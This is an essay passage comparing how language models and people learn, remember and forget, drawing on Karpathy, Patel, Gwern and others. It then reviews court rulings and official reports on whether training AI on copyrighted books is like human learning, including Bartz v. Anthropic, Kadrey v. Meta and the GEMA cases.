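The lack of a fast system has a clearer effect after pretraining. Karpathy told Patel that people seem to build up something like a context window during the day and distil it into the brain's "weights" during sleep, whereas a model starts every conversation from the same place. An engineer gets better at inspecting bridges after a year of doing it, but a model's weights don't change after a year of answering questions about bridges. Developers can train a model further on new material, and *EVAF* describes a way to write selected experiences into the weights, but neither happens just because people use the model.

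### Recalling and rereading

Trying to remember something strengthens a person's memory of it. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages. Some students then read them again, while others wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later the students who had reread the passages recalled slightly more, but a week later those who had written down what they remembered recalled clearly more.

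Pretraining is closer to the second method than to rereading, because the model has to predict each token before the program corrects it. But the model only practises continuing the text in its original order. A student can also put an argument into their own words, ask what follows from it, or notice that it contradicts another book. Karpathy thinks this is how people learn from reading. He describes a book as a set of prompts for the reader's own thinking, or for a discussion with friends, and would like pretraining to include a stage in which the model thinks through what it reads and reconciles it with what it already knows.

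Karpathy also explained why developers can't just have a model write down its thoughts about a chapter and then train on them. Any one answer may look good, but if you ask the model ten times you get nearly the same answer, just as ChatGPT seemed to him to know only three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. He thinks people also become more repetitive with age, and that talking to others helps prevent it.

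These differences probably affect what a model retains. For instance, a student who had turned a sentence around in their head would be unlikely to suffer from the reversal curse. A model can get part of the benefit of rephrasing if other people have already stated the fact in several ways in its training text.

### How each one forgets

Students do most of their forgetting after lessons end, whereas a model's weights stay the same after training, even if people use it ten years later.

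A model forgets during training, when corrections from one text disturb what it learned from another. This is why the experimental models forgot passages they saw only early in training, and why small models failed to learn rare tasks. Gwern argues that models keep forgetting and relearning facts this way, and that this makes it harder for them to build general ideas on those facts.

A model trained only on biology and then only on history would probably lose much of its biology. Developers reduce this problem by mixing their training text, so that biology, history and computer code keep coming back. Replay in the brain does something similar by mixing old events with new ones. Schools usually teach topics in sequence and rely on pupils to remember the earlier ones.

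People and models still both tend to keep what they meet often and lose what they meet rarely. But what a person retains also partly depends on how they use their knowledge after school, whereas what a model retains depends on its training text. A doctor who stops using biochemistry gradually forgets it, but a model keeps whatever biochemistry it learned even if nobody ever asks about it.

### Pretraining as a crude form of evolution

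Pretraining may be better compared to evolution than to school, because a student starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model starts as random numbers. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" and gives the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother minutes after birth, before it has had time to learn how. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, so developers get a useful starting point by training a model to imitate documents that people have written, which Karpathy says produces something more like a ghost than an animal.

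Patel objected that evolution gives people a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, which pretraining does supply. He also pointed out that human DNA, which he put at three gigabytes, could not specify every connection in the brain. Three gigabytes is 24 billion bits, about a four-hundredth of the 10 trillion bits that Mollica and Piantadosi cite as an estimate for the brain's synapses.

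Patel then suggested that pretraining does resemble evolution in one respect, because it also teaches a model to learn from examples in its context window, just as evolution produced a brain that can learn. Karpathy said that Patel was right to push back, and replied with his distinction between picking up knowledge and becoming intelligent.

Patel is right about the knowledge schools teach. Nobody is born knowing the capital of France, and a model learns it in pretraining. But evolution must supply more than a way of learning, or a zebra could not run soon after birth. Some developmental psychologists also think infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. So pretraining provides some of what people get from evolution and some of what they learn at school, and Karpathy's comparison covers only the first.

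The heads of two AI companies have reached similar conclusions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), placed pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence said in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that pretraining has no human analogue, although it is meant to play the role of both childhood and evolution.

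If pretraining also has to do evolution's work, it is less surprising that it takes trillions of tokens, and unfair to compare them with a student's reading alone. Sutskever doubts that this explains the whole gap. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them from few examples. He infers that people have a better way of learning. He also thinks a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would not make some of the mistakes models make. He offered no measurement of depth. Patel noted that models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, but the argument about evolution concerns how much practice a learner needs, not how good it can become.

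### Hazy memory and working memory

Karpathy's comparison of the weights to a hazy memory, and of the context window to working memory, is more useful for predicting what a model will do. It explains why a model answers questions about a book better when the chapter is in its context window. It is less accurate for particular texts, since Llama 3.1 70B's memory of *1984* is not hazy. People's memories are uneven in the same way, as someone may forget most of a novel and still remember its first line.

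Human working memory is also far smaller than a context window. It holds only a handful of items, whereas Amodei mentions context windows of a million tokens, enough for several books, all of which the model can consult word for word.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares the context window to the hippocampus, and compares further training on its contents to memory consolidation during sleep. Karpathy thought it was not obvious what a model's hippocampus would be. Like the hippocampus, the context window stores specific things immediately, but its contents normally disappear when the conversation ends. Amodei places learning from the context window between people's short-term and long-term learning, which seems about right.

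This suggests comparing a model that answers questions about a text in its context window to a student who reads a chapter and answers questions on it the same afternoon. Pretraining would then correspond to everything that enabled the student to follow the chapter, including what they inherited and all they had heard and read before. Models, however, lack a reliable way to keep what they learn from the context window.

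### Whether forgetting helps people to think

Some people think forgetting gives students general ability. Patel suggested to Karpathy that young children are the best learners we know of, although they later remember nothing of their first years. Models can recite Wikipedia pages but are slower to pick up abstract ideas, and adults fall between children and models. Karpathy bases his case for a cognitive core on the same idea, and he called people's poor memory "a feature" because it forces them to look for patterns.

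Children are a doubtful example. They forget early events, but as Gwern notes, this does not seem to damage their language or movement. Learning a language also takes a great deal of memorising, because a child cannot work out most word meanings from a rule.

Karpathy also overstated how well models memorise. He said a model can recite a completely random sequence after one or two rounds of training on it. But the model that Huang, Yang and Potts tested could recite only about five tokens of scrambled text that had appeared once in its ordinary training. Training on that sequence alone might give a different result, but pretraining doesn't work that way.

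The best-known human case is Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades. Gwern writes that he remembered almost everything he saw or heard, but had trouble with figurative language, reading and even faces. He could recall exactly how a face had looked, but this did not help him recognise it when it looked different. Kim Peek, who memorised books as a small child, could not explain many common proverbs.

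These cases fit the idea that too much detail gets in the way of abstraction, but they cannot show that the memory caused the difficulty. Shereshevsky also had synaesthesia, in which one sense sets off another, and the vivid images that came with words and sounds may have distracted him. Many people with exceptional memories of Peek's kind have brain injuries or other neurological conditions, which could cause both the memory and the difficulty. The mathematician John von Neumann could also recite pages of books, and Gwern's suggestion that this made him less original is hardly evidence of a handicap.

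Gwern nevertheless argues that too much memorising is "the enemy of abstraction". On this view, a model that can reduce its errors by memorising learns a collection of shortcuts and never finds the underlying rule. But Gwern also cites experiments on spaced repetition, in which people review material at intervals, that show remembering more tends to improve understanding. This fits the findings of Feldman and of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues that retaining rare examples can help a learner. Forgetting probably helps only if the lost details were not needed to find the pattern, and a learner often cannot tell this in advance.

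Karpathy wants a model of about a billion parameters, with little room for trivia, whereas Gwern proposes one of 10 trillion to 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. Training would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the weights. Large changes would keep pushing the model out of solutions based on memorising until it reached one based on general rules. The model would then remember few facts, like a person, and generalise better than current models. The idea extends grokking, the delayed learning of a general rule, from small models to very large ones.

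Gwern suggests trying the method on arithmetic first. Researchers would train some small models the ordinary way and others the new way, then compare them on only the hardest sums, about one in a thousand, where memorised answers and rules of thumb help least. It would be acceptable for the new models to do worse at first, as long as they improved faster. Gwern expects early attempts to look like failures, which would make it hard for researchers to tell whether the idea was wrong or they had stopped too soon.

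## The human-learning argument in copyright disputes

AI companies also use the comparison with a student as a legal defence. Pretraining requires copying enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and a company that needed permission for all of it might have to pay a very large number of authors. Nobody has to pay an author for learning from a book, so a company that persuades a judge that training is a kind of learning could save a great deal of money.

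In the United States the argument is mostly about fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the work's market. They tend to favour "transformative" uses, which have a new purpose.

### Learning as a defence

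The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made the academic case in "Fair Learning" (2021). Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Lemley and Casey argued that when people copy expression only to learn the ideas in it, this is often fair use, and that machines should get the same treatment. They thought the question was much harder when a system learns in order to copy expression, for example to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

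Lemley later co-wrote the study that extracted a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. The study is compatible with his earlier defence, which covers learning ideas. Researchers have to test whether a particular model has also memorised the words.

The companies' version of the argument is simpler. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, asked for public comments on AI in 2023, and Meta replied that the process behind generative AI is similar to human learning. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes this and similar comments, including one from the Committee for Justice, which saw no fundamental difference between a developer's temporary copies and what people do when they learn from examples.

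The argument was most successful in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. The authors themselves compared training a model to training a person to read and write, and said they should be able to prevent it. In his *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, June 2025), Judge William Alsup wrote that authors can charge for a copy of a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge readers each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He added that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not break the law, so it did not matter to him that Anthropic had picked the books for their good writing.

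The plaintiffs also said that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works. In his view, the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition.

Alsup accepted, for the sake of argument, the authors' claim that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word, so his ruling did not depend on the companies' claim that training text disappears. He still found the training fair because the authors did not allege that any copied text had reached a user. Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to prevent that. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if users had received infringing text. This is consistent with his imaginary reader, who may memorise a novel but may not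 publish it.

Being allowed to learn from a book does not entitle a student to steal it. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. The company later settled for $1.5 billion, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

### Objections to the comparison

The Copyright Office had rejected the argument in its May 2025 report, a month before Alsup's ruling. Its first objection is that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student could not copy every book in the library for their own education, and would have to buy or borrow them. The Office sees no reason to give a computer more freedom.

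Its second objection is that people learn differently from models. People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their personalities and memories, whereas training involves making perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

The contrast between imperfect impressions and perfect copies is misleading, because it compares a student's memory with a developer's files. According to Alsup, Anthropic's engineers made these files by copying each chosen book from the library into a training set, making a cleaned version, and converting that into tokens, which they copied repeatedly during training. A student who photocopies a chapter also has a perfect copy, however little of it they remember. The fair comparison is between a student's memory and the model's weights, which hold an imperfect impression of most books and a nearly perfect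 one of a few.

The Office treats the weights as a separate question. Its first objection does not depend on them, because copying the whole library without permission would be just as much a problem if the student or the model forgot every word.

The Office also disputes the idea that models learn only what copyright doesn't protect. It says they absorb how writers choose and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it calls "the essence of linguistic expression". This is a good reply to companies that describe training as mere statistical analysis, but a weaker one to Alsup, who thought people were free to learn style as well.

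The Office nevertheless concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large, varied dataset will often be transformative. The report does not bind judges, though Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* notes that they may find it persuasive. The R Street Institute's *Copyright AI Training and Innovation* criticises the report as too cautious about fair use.

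Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court as Alsup, criticized the schoolchildren comparison two days after Alsup made it. He was ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He gave the example of biographies of Lyndon Johnson. Robert Caro's famous one would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known ones would lose sales to machine-written rivals, and fewer people would write them.

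Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had barely made this argument and had offered no evidence for it. He stressed that the ruling covered only those thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

The judges disagree mainly about law. Alsup thinks copyright is not meant to prevent competition from works that copy nothing, however many there are. Chhabria thinks copyright exists to preserve the incentive to write, so the number of competing works matters a great deal. His objection would be just as strong if a model learned exactly as a child does, because the model could still flood the market.

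Campaigners on both sides have also criticised the rulings. The Copyright Alliance represents rights holders, and its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls Alsup's comparison absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise and recite. Recitation was not at issue in *Bartz*, because the plaintiffs had not alleged it. The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) replies to Chhabria that, on the evidence so far, AI tends to help people research and create rather than replace them. This is a prediction about markets, on which Chhabria had asked for evidence.

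### Copies inside the model

If the weights contain a copy of a book, anyone who copies the weights copies the book. The Copyright Office thinks there is a strong argument that this happens wherever a model can produce a text that the prompt did not supply. Nobody can read the text in the numbers, but the law only requires that a machine can display the work. The Office mentions that people downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. The comparison with a student fails in practice here because a person who knows a novel by heart cannot hand out copies of their memory.

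European judges gave two apparently opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model generates images. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, holding that a model which does not store or reproduce protected works cannot be an infringing copy. She described Stable Diffusion's weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

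GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI made a version of the student comparison, arguing that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The judges disagreed because they thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the models must contain the lyrics and ruled that this counts as copying. They accepted that the European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, can cover copies made to assemble training data, but ruled that it does not cover lyrics memorised in the finished model.

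The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that making the weights involved copying its photographs, not that the weights stored them. Smith therefore had no reason to decide what follows when a model can recite a work, whereas the Munich judges had the recited lyrics in front of them. One can consistently hold both that Stable Diffusion had not kept Getty's photographs and that OpenAI's models had kept nine songs.

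Later decisions have not settled the matter:

- **Munich, July 2026.** GEMA also won most of its case against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. Whether the AI stores the songs was a central question, as Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reported. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges found that Suno had infringed copyright in the training, the model, the offer of the model to the public, and its output. They compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose detail. They even applied American fair use law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that Suno had got the songs by circumventing YouTube's download restrictions. Suno has to pay damages, Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports.
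- **London, November 2026.** Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal will leave some questions open whatever the result.
- **Luxembourg, November 2026.** The European Union's Court of Justice received advice in its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher had brought against Google. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General, advised it not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

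Szpunar gave a provisional view on training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He finds that training involves copying, and he considers the trained model separately from the steps that produce it. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining usually permits training if the developer had lawful access to the works. The Court often follows such advice but does not have to. The exception applies to automated analysis that looks for "patterns, trends and correlations", so a European developer can rely on it without claiming that a model learns like a person.

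### What depends on retention

Much of the law would be the same whatever models retained.

| Legal question | Does the answer depend on what the weights hold? |
|---|---|
| May a developer copy books to assemble training data? | Mostly not, because those copies exist before training begins |
| May a developer take the books from pirate sites? | No |
| Do machine-written competitors count as harm to an author's market? | No, because a model can write them without reciting anything |
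| Does copying or distributing the model also copy a book? | Yes, and the answer may differ from book to book |
| Does a chatbot's answer infringe copyright? | Often, though a chatbot can also copy from a web page in its context window |

Even where retention matters, it may not decide the case. Alsup assumed near-total memorisation and still found the training fair, but he relied on Anthropic's filters, which work only because users reach Claude through Anthropic's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter, so his reasoning may not extend to a developer that publishes weights containing whole novels.

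Authors also have to show that a model memorised their own book. Chhabria found that Llama could not produce enough of the thirteen authors' books to matter. Llama 3.1 70B can barely recite *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. J. K. Rowling would have had much stronger evidence, because the same model can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book.

Copyright does not protect facts, so a model may retain everything a history book reports about the French Revolution without retaining anything the historian owns. Facts about a novel are less straightforward because the author made them up. In 1998 an American appeals court ruled against the publisher of a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, which contained hardly any long quotations. The court held that facts about invented characters are the writers' creative expression. A model that can identify Winston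 Smith's workplace but cannot reproduce a line of *1984* might therefore still have retained something that copyright protects. One such answer would be very unlikely to infringe, but a detailed retelling of the plot might.
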